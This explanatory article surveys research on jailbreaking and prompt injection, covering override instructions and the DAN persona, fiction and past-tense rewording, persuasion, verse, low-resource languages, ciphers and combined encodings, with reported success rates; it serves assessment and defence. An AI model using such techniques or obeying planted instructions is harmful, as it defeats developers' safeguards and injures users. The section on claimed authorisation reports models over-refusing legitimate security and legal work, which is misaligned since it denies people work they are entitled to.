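# How the many ways of prompting a language model widen the range of attacks on it

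## Why one request can be asked in many ways

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do many programs that search the web, write code or sort email. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building weapons or committing fraud. Ever since ChatGPT came out, users have found that a model may refuse a request made in plain words but answer the same request when it is written as a scene in a story, in a less common language or in a simple code.

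It is hard to judge how exposed a deployed model is to attack, because each forbidden request can take an enormous number of forms and an attacker needs only one that works. A deployed model here means a model in use by others, together with the filters, tools and account rules around it. A tester can easily check that the model refuses a list of forbidden requests, but it may still comply with the same requests in other forms.

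### What a prompt contains

A prompt is everything a language model reads before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached or retrieved material. The user's question is usually a small part of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. Some messages come from OpenAI, the developer who built the application or the user. Others are the model's earlier answers or the output of tools, such as the text of a fetched web page. Messages can contain images and sound as well as text, and users typically see only some of the messages.

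Software then cuts all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one sequence. Special tokens mark where one turn ends and the next begins, as Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

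OpenAI aims to train its models to rank messages by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from a web page or an attached file has no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it some. But the model still processes both an operator's rule and a sentence from a stranger's web page as tokens that make some continuations more likely than others.

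### What safety training adds

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. From this text it learns languages, literary genres, programming notations and a good deal of dangerous or unpleasant material. Developers then train it on conversations. People write example answers or compare pairs of answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

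Safety training uses examples to teach a model what to refuse, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can never cover every situation that comes up in use. OpenAI adds that a model can give the right answers during training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently when conditions change. For instance, a model might learn to refuse requests that contain certain alarming words, which would look like good judgement until somebody made the same request without them.

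### The layers around the model

Attackers face other safeguards besides trained refusals. OpenAI's 2026 account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release also lists system-level classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks the forbidden ones. Offline detection can lead the company to act against an account even after the model has answered. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering of safeguards defence in depth, in which another safeguard may limit the damage if one fails.

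An assessor has to specify which configuration of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A prompt that draws a forbidden answer from one configuration may fail on the other, so a success rate reported for "the model" could be badly wrong for either product.

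### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary software flaws

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. The person who writes it is attacking the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The victim is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong and may never find out.

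People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison complained about the confusion in a 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing." According to Real Python, a site for programmers, the standard list of security risks from OWASP, a software security foundation, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two do overlap, since text planted in a document can contain a jailbreak. The distinction is still useful because they put different people at risk and call for different remedies. Refusing dangerous requests does little to protect the recruiter, whose model received a harmless instruction from the wrong person.

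Both differ from the flaws that security engineers know best, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers can fix this properly with parameterised queries, which make the database treat anything entered in that field as data, even if it looks like code. This works because a database language has a grammar that defines what counts as an instruction, and because the programmer can usually specify which inputs a field should accept.

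A language model has no formal specification of which requests to accept. People value it because it accepts nearly anything they write, and no grammar can separate forbidden requests from permitted ones, because they differ in meaning and purpose. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and this warning applies equally to jailbreaks.

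### Two causes

To explain why rewording or re-encoding a request can defeat a refusal, researchers most often start from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which names two causes and tests methods built on each. The paper used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests, with the answers labelled by hand.

The researchers called one cause competing objectives. Training pushes a model to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can set them against each other, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction that looks harmless or by writing something very improbable. One method had the model begin its answer with a phrase that a refusal would hardly ever follow. OpenAI's GPT-4 then gave forbidden answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 3% when the researchers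 asked plainly. When they replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, the rate fell to 6%. A second method banned the usual wording of refusals and reached 25%, and reversing its rules brought the rate to zero. There were 32 requests, so 22% is seven answers and 6% is two. Either comparison alone is weak evidence, but it is stronger evidence that both methods got more forbidden answers than their altered versions did.

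The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means the model understands more kinds of input than its safety training covered. The researchers' clearest case was Base64, a standard way to write computer data as ordinary letters and digits. Large models learn to read it in pretraining, but safety training probably contained few or no requests in that form. The researchers' main Base64 method worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. With the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked on only 3%, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, because that model mostly could not follow the encoded text.

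One popular role-play prompt worked less often on the more capable model, succeeding on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 compared with 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale changes which attacks work, but that scale alone would remove neither cause.

All these models are old, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists new safety training techniques among the changes. This fits the 2023 account reasonably well, since Wei and colleagues blamed the narrowness of safety training and never claimed that better training was useless. Researchers still use their explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses both causes to explain why safety training fails, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*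 (2026) cites competing objectives.

Mismatched generalisation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and described their confirmation as indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues say the causes of failure are insufficiently understood and propose another, lack of robustness. Safety training may include so few examples of some kind of harmful request that a small change to the prompt gets the model to answer. This may not always be separable from mismatched generalisation. Under either explanation, a model's refusal of one wording gives an assessor only weak evidence of how it will respond to wordings very different from those in its safety training.

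### From prompting methods to a number of attacks

Mismatched generalisation, unlike competing objectives, ties the number of possible attacks to the number of prompting methods, that is, ways of putting a request to a model. Someone can ask for something forbidden in any form of input the model understands. The refusal has to carry over to each form separately, and any form where it does not can be used for an attack. A model that learns a new language or notation becomes more useful, but it also gains another form in which its refusals might fail. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attack research, makes the related observation that seemingly unrelated attack strategies can all be traced to basic capabilities such as completing text, following instructions and generalising to new domains.

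Prompting methods also combine. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an attacker can choose among 12 framings (a direct question, a story, an examination exercise and so on), 30 languages, 10 encodings with ordinary spelling as one of them, and 4 forms of dialogue, from a single message to a gradual conversation. For one request that gives

12 × 30 × 10 × 4 = 14,400 combinations.

The plain question in English is one of the 14,400. A thirty-first language would add 480 more, and a choice between typed text and a picture of the text would double the total. An assessor with a list of 100 forbidden requests would face 1.44 million prompts, even if each were tried only once. Wei and colleagues foresaw this, describing a "combinatorially growing attack surface".

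Many of these combinations fail, so the count is not a measure of risk. The model cannot read some of them. When Wei and colleagues used a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's outcomes and 91% of Claude's were unclear, meaning the model neither refused nor answered the question. With other combinations, the model still refuses, or its answer is too garbled to use. A classifier may block even a complete answer.

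The combinations also do not succeed or fail independently. If a developer blocked one of the 12 framings in every language, encoding and form of dialogue, 1,200 combinations would stop working at once. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude v1.3, which refused every request that came as role-play, apparently after training against it. Yet at least one other method still worked for each of the 32 forbidden requests, and some combinations of simple methods worked far better than those methods did alone.

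### The assessor's task

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda of more than 200 open questions, that nobody had formalised what an attacker of a language model may do or is trying to achieve. This was easier in image recognition, where researchers can at least limit the attacker to small changes in the pixels. Researchers also had no common standard for a successful attack. Some teams checked whether the answer opened with an agreeable phrase, others used a trained classifier, and others read the answers themselves. The agenda also left open whether robustness against one type of attack carries over to another.

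Anyone assessing a deployed model has to estimate how it will respond to prompts that nobody tried, because tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The assessor first needs to know which prompting methods exist, and then which to test, since they can't test them all. The next question is what a test result predicts about a model in use, where many people may make many attempts. The last is what a developer can promise about every possible prompt, which some mathematical proofs address.

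The order matters because a mistake in one step affects the steps after it. If the list of methods leaves out a whole family, no test will include that family, and a low attack success rate may reflect the gap in the list as much as the strength of the model.

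## Rewording: instructions, role-play, persuasion and style

The simplest prompting methods keep a request in ordinary language and change only its framing. An attacker might tell the model to ignore its rules, give it a role to play, claim to be a police officer, plead with it or ask in verse. None of this takes technical skill, and users discovered much of it within months of ChatGPT's release.

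A filter that looks for known wording, such as stock phrases from earlier jailbreaks or the names of dangerous things, misses many reworded attacks, for reasons that vary somewhat by method.

### Overriding instructions and personas

In an overriding instruction, the attacker tells the model that its earlier rules no longer apply. This exploits competing objectives, because the model can now refuse only by disobeying an instruction. Assigning a persona is less direct. The attacker describes a character with no rules and asks the model to answer as that character. A refusal would be out of character, which makes it a less likely continuation of the text.

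The best-known persona is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which users were already sharing by January 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or put into public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. When they grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of text, DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread group. Later groups combined several methods in one prompt, such as an overriding instruction, a claim that a special developer mode was on, and a demand that the model always answer. Others set the conversation in a fictional world or declared it an exception to the usual ethical rules. Most of this was amateur work, and 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only one.

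The researchers then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, asking each question five times. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 69%, and the best prompt came close to 100%. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These figures overstate the prompts' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The policy covered topics such as political lobbying and legal advice as well as malware and violence.

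In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, on which the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts fell below 10%. Shen and colleagues inferred that the company had added an undisclosed safeguard. The improvement depended heavily on wording, because changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Anyone can rewrite a persona such as DAN in new words. A filter could look for the meaning instead, but most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game, so a filter broad enough to catch them might block a popular and legitimate use.

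*Blind Compliance* (2026) states that efforts to make models robust to persona attacks have had minimal success. This seems too sweeping for individual prompts. Most of them stopped working on ChatGPT within a year, and in 2023 Claude v1.3 already refused every role-play request that Wei and colleagues tried. The claim is more plausible for persona attacks as a method, since the old prompts needed little rewriting to work again.

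Research on models' internal activity offers a partial explanation of why role-play can weaken refusals. Developers train a chat model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how close it is to that character. In one example, a prompt cast a Qwen model as a broker of illegal financial information. The activity moved away from the assistant character as the model began to comply, and ordinary how-to questions moved it back. When the researchers capped this movement, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. If this holds widely, a model's refusals depend partly on its default character, and a persona weakens them by displacing that character.

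### Fiction and the past tense

An attacker can put the request inside a story by asking for a scene in which somebody explains the forbidden thing. The model may then write out information it would have refused to give directly. Both causes of failure can contribute, since the instruction to continue the story competes with the training to refuse, and a request in the form of a scene may look unlike the examples in safety training. Filters do badly against this attack because it needs no stock phrase, and because legitimate crime fiction uses the same vocabulary.

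Changing the tense of a request puts some of the same distance between the user and the act, with far less text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past. GPT-4o gave forbidden answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each, though some of that rise must come from the extra tries. The future tense worked less well, which suggested to the researchers that models treat questions about history as less harmful than hypothetical ones.

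A filter that looks for dangerous subjects could still catch a question reworded in the past tense, but one that looks for jailbreak phrases would find none. The researchers also showed that adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training could defend it against the attack. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, but the developer has to think of the rewording first.

### Claims of authority and permission

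A user can also claim a professional need, or permission from someone in charge. The model's training to help with legitimate work then competes with its training to refuse. Nothing in the text proves the claim, and a filter cannot pick out false claims because honest professionals use the same words.

Recent evidence suggests that a bare claim of authorisation often makes refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mentions and put the same tasks to the models again, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that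 the mentions themselves raise refusals, even if students mention authorisation mainly when a request sounds bad. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports something similar for small models that an organisation can run on its own machines. Llama, Gemma and Apertus models refused prompts on criminal-law topics more often when the prompt opened by claiming to come from a lawyer, and on average more often still when it claimed to come from a supreme court. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of 1,000 requests without a claim, and adding one changed its refusal rate little.

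Neither study measures how often a false credential gets a forbidden answer, and the models in the competition study date from 2024. But the studies do show that an assessor can't assume that adding a credential always strengthens an attack.

### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to comply or puts social pressure on it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences, grouped into 13 strategies. The techniques include evidence, logical argument, flattery, appeals to emotion, threats and lies. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using any of the techniques.

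In a first test, they applied every technique to 42 requests, produced 20 versions of each combination, and sent all 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, and threats were among the least. The ranking varied by subject, so blocking a few techniques would not have solved the problem. The prompts also had no common template that a filter could recognise, because each was a coherent paragraph making a case.

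The second test produced the paper's main figure, a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of 50 requests, the attacker could go through all 40 techniques up to ten times, for a maximum of 400 prompts. Claude 1 and Claude 2 gave no forbidden answers in three rounds, or up to 120 prompts per request, so even in 2024 persuasion did not work equally well on all models. Zeng and colleagues thought Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain Claude's resistance, but they did not test this.

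Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania have since run much larger experiments with better controls. Their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. GPT-4o mini complied with objectionable requests, such as insulting the user, 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% with it.

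The main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances. For each principle of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

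These percentages overstate how often models help with a typical forbidden request. After a pilot, the researchers kept only the substances for which the models sometimes helped and sometimes refused, so the rates describe borderline requests. The rates also include partial answers, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article based partly on interviews with the researchers.

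The most effective principle was commitment, in which the user first gets help with an easier request of the same kind. It raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%, and praise only from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the effect depended so much on how they had worded each principle. Results from the control prompts, which did not use the principle under test, support this warning. With the same models and substances, average compliance ranged from 19% for one set of controls to 57% for another, a difference more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

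The Wharton researchers think that models respond to flattery because they learn from human writing, where people defer to experts and do favours for friends, and that later training strengthens the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. In support of this, they told Dolan that a model was more likely to take an action if told that a survey of people favoured it, while a survey of AIs had no effect.

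They also told Dolan that compliance plummets when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so they had to make some of their cues subtler. A crude appeal might therefore do worse on these models than a plain request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Til Jordan found an even sharper split among nine commercial models tested in August 2026. The tests used a sales technique in which the asker makes an excessive request, is turned down and then makes a smaller one. Anthropic's Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The same technique cut compliance from 24.7% to 1.7% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

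Jordan asked the models for negative opinions about kinds of institution, which is very different from asking for help with weapons or fraud. When he tried the technique on public safety benchmark requests that the models had refused, it did not significantly increase any model's compliance. Persuasion still works on some 2026 models for some requests, but results from one company's model poorly predict results from another's.

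### Tone and genre

An attacker can also change a request's tone or genre, for example from neutral to fearful or from prose to verse, while leaving its content much the same. This need not involve false credentials or invented characters. Mismatched generalisation is the natural explanation for why it works, since safety training may have covered mainly plainly worded requests. A filter for known wording fails because a tone has no fixed phrases and a metaphor can replace the words the filter is meant to catch.

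Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful prompts from three public datasets in eleven tones, using both fixed templates and free rewrites by GPT-4.1, and tested them on 16 models. The attack success rate rose most on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, from 7% to 64.5% on one dataset with the free rewrites. On the same prompts, the rate for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B rose from 1.5% to 7%. Fearful, curious and compassionate tones worked best, and hostile ones did poorly.

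However, no single tone scored above 14% on any dataset when averaged over the models, so the higher figures appear to count a request as a success if it worked in any of the eleven tones. An attacker can try all eleven, but some of the gain then comes from making eleven attempts. Tone itself does seem to matter, because the 64.5% figure fell to 21% when GPT-4.1 restated the prompts neutrally before the model saw them.

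The best-known result in this area comes from *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, each ending in an explicit instruction. They tried each poem once on each of 25 models from nine companies, and the poems succeeded 62% of the time. For a larger comparison, they took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek R1 turn them into verse. The prose originals got forbidden answers 8% of the time and the verse versions 43%. Three judge models assessed the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

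The results for individual models don't support the title's claim that poetry is a universal jailbreak. Poetry raised the attack success rate from 9% to 77% on DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and from 10% to 67% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rate rose only from 1.1% to 6.1% on GPT-5 and from 0.8% to 1.5% on GPT-5 nano, and it fell from 2.3% to 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. That would make their low rates less reassuring, but it can't explain why the full-sized GPT-5 also had a low rate.

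Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find out which part of a poem makes an attack succeed. On Qwen3-14B, a model whose internals they could inspect, verse raised the success rate from 10% to 47%. They then removed or added one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of poem and prose, and no single device was decisive. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced the writer to replace an alarming word with a milder one. Putting explicit harmful terms back into the poems, and taking them out of the prose, changed the outcomes.

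The researchers also examined the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes. From these patterns they could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate at predicting whether a given poem would get an unsafe answer. The model processes verse differently from prose, but this difference doesn't make it more likely to refuse. Refusal seems to depend a good deal on particular words and familiar phrasing, at least in this one fairly small model.

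For models from 2026, the main evidence is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same group in Rome. It recasts AILuminate requests as exercises in literary, theological or philosophical interpretation. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the recast ones 55%. The models again differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the recast requests, Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.6%, GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 81%. Neither Claude 4.6 model gave unsafe answers to requests about weapons of mass destruction.

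Style accounts for only part of the 55%, because each prompt also gives the model an analytical task, which introduces competing objectives. The judge models also had instructions to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, and a long interpretation of an allegory leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal. Even so, a gap of 51 points is too large for strict marking alone to explain. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well do better, given the robustness gains OpenAI reports, but none of these style studies includes them.

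### One model under several wordings

Several of these studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and the table compares its results from three that used requests for harmful material. The last two rows come from one test in the Wharton study, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*. In both, someone in a short scene asks how to make a steroid, and the scenes differ only in who asks.

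| Wording | Study | Success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate requests, plain | Bisconti and colleagues | 2.3% |
| The same requests in machine-written verse | Bisconti and colleagues | 0.6% |
| 20 hand-written poems | Bisconti and colleagues | 10% |
| AILuminate requests as humanities exercises | Galisai and colleagues | 25.5% |
| Steroid question from a stranger | Knowledge at Wharton | 6% |
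| Steroid question from a relative | Knowledge at Wharton | 66% |

The studies used different judges and partly different requests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But an assessor who had tested this model only on the plain requests and the machine-written verse would have had 2,400 results, nearly all refusals, and good reason to call the model robust to changes of style. The results of the humanities exercises, which start from the same benchmark, would have surprised that assessor.

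Style experiments can test whether a refusal depends on what the user is asking for, in a way that work on personas and credentials can't. A claim to be a doctor gives the model new information about the user, so a different answer could be reasonable. Verse or a frightened tone adds almost no such information, so a refusal based on the request itself should survive the change.

This holds only if the rewriting keeps the request fixed. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model then complied every time for 263 of them. If turning a request into a poem shifts it from instructions towards explanation, the model could answer without any failure of safety training, and a careless judge would count the answer as a jailbreak.

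Because style affects results, an assessor can conclude less from a large test if all its prompts share one style. A single model wrote all 1,200 requests in verse from a single set of instructions, so they give a fairly precise estimate for that kind of verse but are closer to a single data point about rewording in general.

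## Re-encoding: languages, ciphers, code and optimised strings

Re-encoding changes the form of a request, whereas rewording leaves it in ordinary language, where a careful reader can still see its purpose. An attacker might translate the request into isiZulu, put it into a cipher, write it as program code, or make up a code and explain it to the model. The prompt may then contain none of the words that a filter is set to detect.

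An encoded request succeeds only if the model understands it and the model's safety training, or a filter, fails to recognise its meaning as forbidden. The model answers with nonsense if the encoding is too obscure and refuses if it is too familiar. The usable encodings lie in between, and their range differs from model to model. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model refused or that it didn't understand, and only the refusals should reassure an operator who plans to move to a more capable model.

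### Languages with little training data

Most text on the web is in a few languages. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) defines a low-resource language as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Kiswahili makes up about 0.01% and isiXhosa less than 0.001%. A model may learn enough of such a language to follow a request in it, but its safety training consisted mainly of English examples.

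In 2023, attackers could often bypass a model's safeguards by machine-translating a harmful request into a low-resource language. Requests in these languages succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In another 2023 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili.

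Translation alone is now a much less effective attack. Marx and Dunaiski tested 47 requests from the dataset behind the Kiswahili result on seven later commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). The choice of language affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones. English still had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, and a test this small could miss a modest effect, though it would be very unlikely to miss one as large as that seen in 2023.

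When Marx and Dunaiski used conversations of several turns, language mattered again, but in the opposite direction. The average success rate was 73% in English, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa, and the two African languages also drew more gibberish. The researchers attribute this to poor machine translation. When native speakers corrected the opening prompts and carried on the conversations themselves, success rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in every African language except Kiswahili, for which they had only one speaker, and by 15 points in English. The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the English prompts needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

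The broadest comparison is *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025), in which Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter put 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages. They worded the requests plainly, then rewrote them as formulas in formal logic, and then placed them inside a prompt that forbids the usual refusals and includes a machine-optimised string. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for three of the models and five of the languages.

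| Model | Form of the request | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 4% | 5.5% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Logic formula | 61% | 61.5% | 54% | 63% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | Optimised prompt | 15% | 32.5% | 5% | 82% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 6% | 4% | 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logic formula | 6% | 6% | 16% | 8.5% | 6% |
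| Claude Sonnet 4 | Optimised prompt | 0% | 45% | 44% | 13% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 6% | 15% | 46.5% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logic formula | 74% | 53.5% | 63% | 30.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Optimised prompt | 94.5% | 85% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 60% |

With plain requests, Llama is safest in English, the pattern familiar from 2023, while GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 vary little between languages. With logic formulas, Llama's pattern reverses, and its rate of unsafe answers rises from 6% to 74% in English but falls from 54% to 30.5% in Bengali. Across all six models, English went from the safest language to the least safe. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual notation better in languages they know well. They did not count unintelligible answers as unsafe, so some of the lower figures for Bengali and Telugu may reflect confusion rather than caution.

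The optimised prompt got no unsafe answers from Sonnet 4 in English, but it got them for 45% of the requests in Chinese. An assessor who tested only in English would have missed this. Chinese has plenty of training data, so the amount of text a language has online is a poor guide to where a given attack will work. No language was safest for every model and form.

An attack's success depends on the script as well as the language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models in 18 languages. On the model Aya, Korean requests succeeded 14% of the time in Korean script and 98% in Latin letters. Yet changing the script of French requests brought the rate to zero. The study counted any answer that its judge did not class as a refusal as a success, so these figures may include answers from a model that had misunderstood the question.

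The same researchers looked inside the models to find out where refusal fails. They trained simple statistical classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity. For languages such as Turkish and Hindi, the classifiers did this well even when the model went on to comply. The information that the request was harmful was present, but too weak along the direction of activity that leads to a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the information itself faded in the later stages of processing. A model can therefore fail to refuse either because it loses the information that a request is harmful or because that information doesn't trigger a refusal, and an assessor can't tell which happened by counting how often the model refuses.

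### Ciphers, notations and code

The first cipher attacks relied on codes that models had learned in pretraining, such as Base64, which Wei and colleagues used. There are few such codes, and developers can add them to safety training one by one. By 2024 the well-known ones had become much less effective. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) tested 11 published encodings on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 320 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. Even when a request counted as a success if any of the 11 encodings worked, the success rate ranged from 15% on GPT-4o mini to 40% on Claude 3 Haiku.

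Attackers can combine encodings to create many more. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) collects 20 reversible ways to transform a text. Some are classic ciphers, some distort spelling or word order, and some wrap the text in a technical format such as Python, JSON or LaTeX. Many of them did poorly on their own. But on every model, the share of requests broken by at least one of the 20 was much higher than the share broken by the best one, so the transformations did not all exploit the same weakness. A developer who trained a model against only the most successful one would have left many of the others working.

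With 20 transformations, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to apply two different ones in sequence and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to apply three. Some combinations make no sense, but thousands remain. When Huang drew 25 combinations at random for each HarmBench request, at least one succeeded for 83.8% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus. A single draw rarely worked, but if the draws were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 84% in 25 draws.

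These results are surprisingly far above the 21% that the 11 published encodings achieved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same requests. More tries and more varied forms explain some of the difference, and scoring probably explains some too. Huang relied on GPT-4o mini to judge the answers, whereas in the bijection paper people also checked every answer the judge model had marked unsafe, because the model alone had produced many false positives. The 84% and 91% are probably too high, but the finding that different transformations work on different requests depends less on the exact scoring.

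Code and formal notation can both hide words and turn a request into a technical exercise, which gives the model a legitimate-looking task to complete. The two effects are hard to separate. When Atil and colleagues replaced the names in their logic formulas with synonyms but kept the structure, success rates changed a good deal for most models and languages, which the notation alone can't explain. Formats can also distort a test. According to the review of low-resource languages, a study of 12 Indian languages found that prompts with a strict JSON format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

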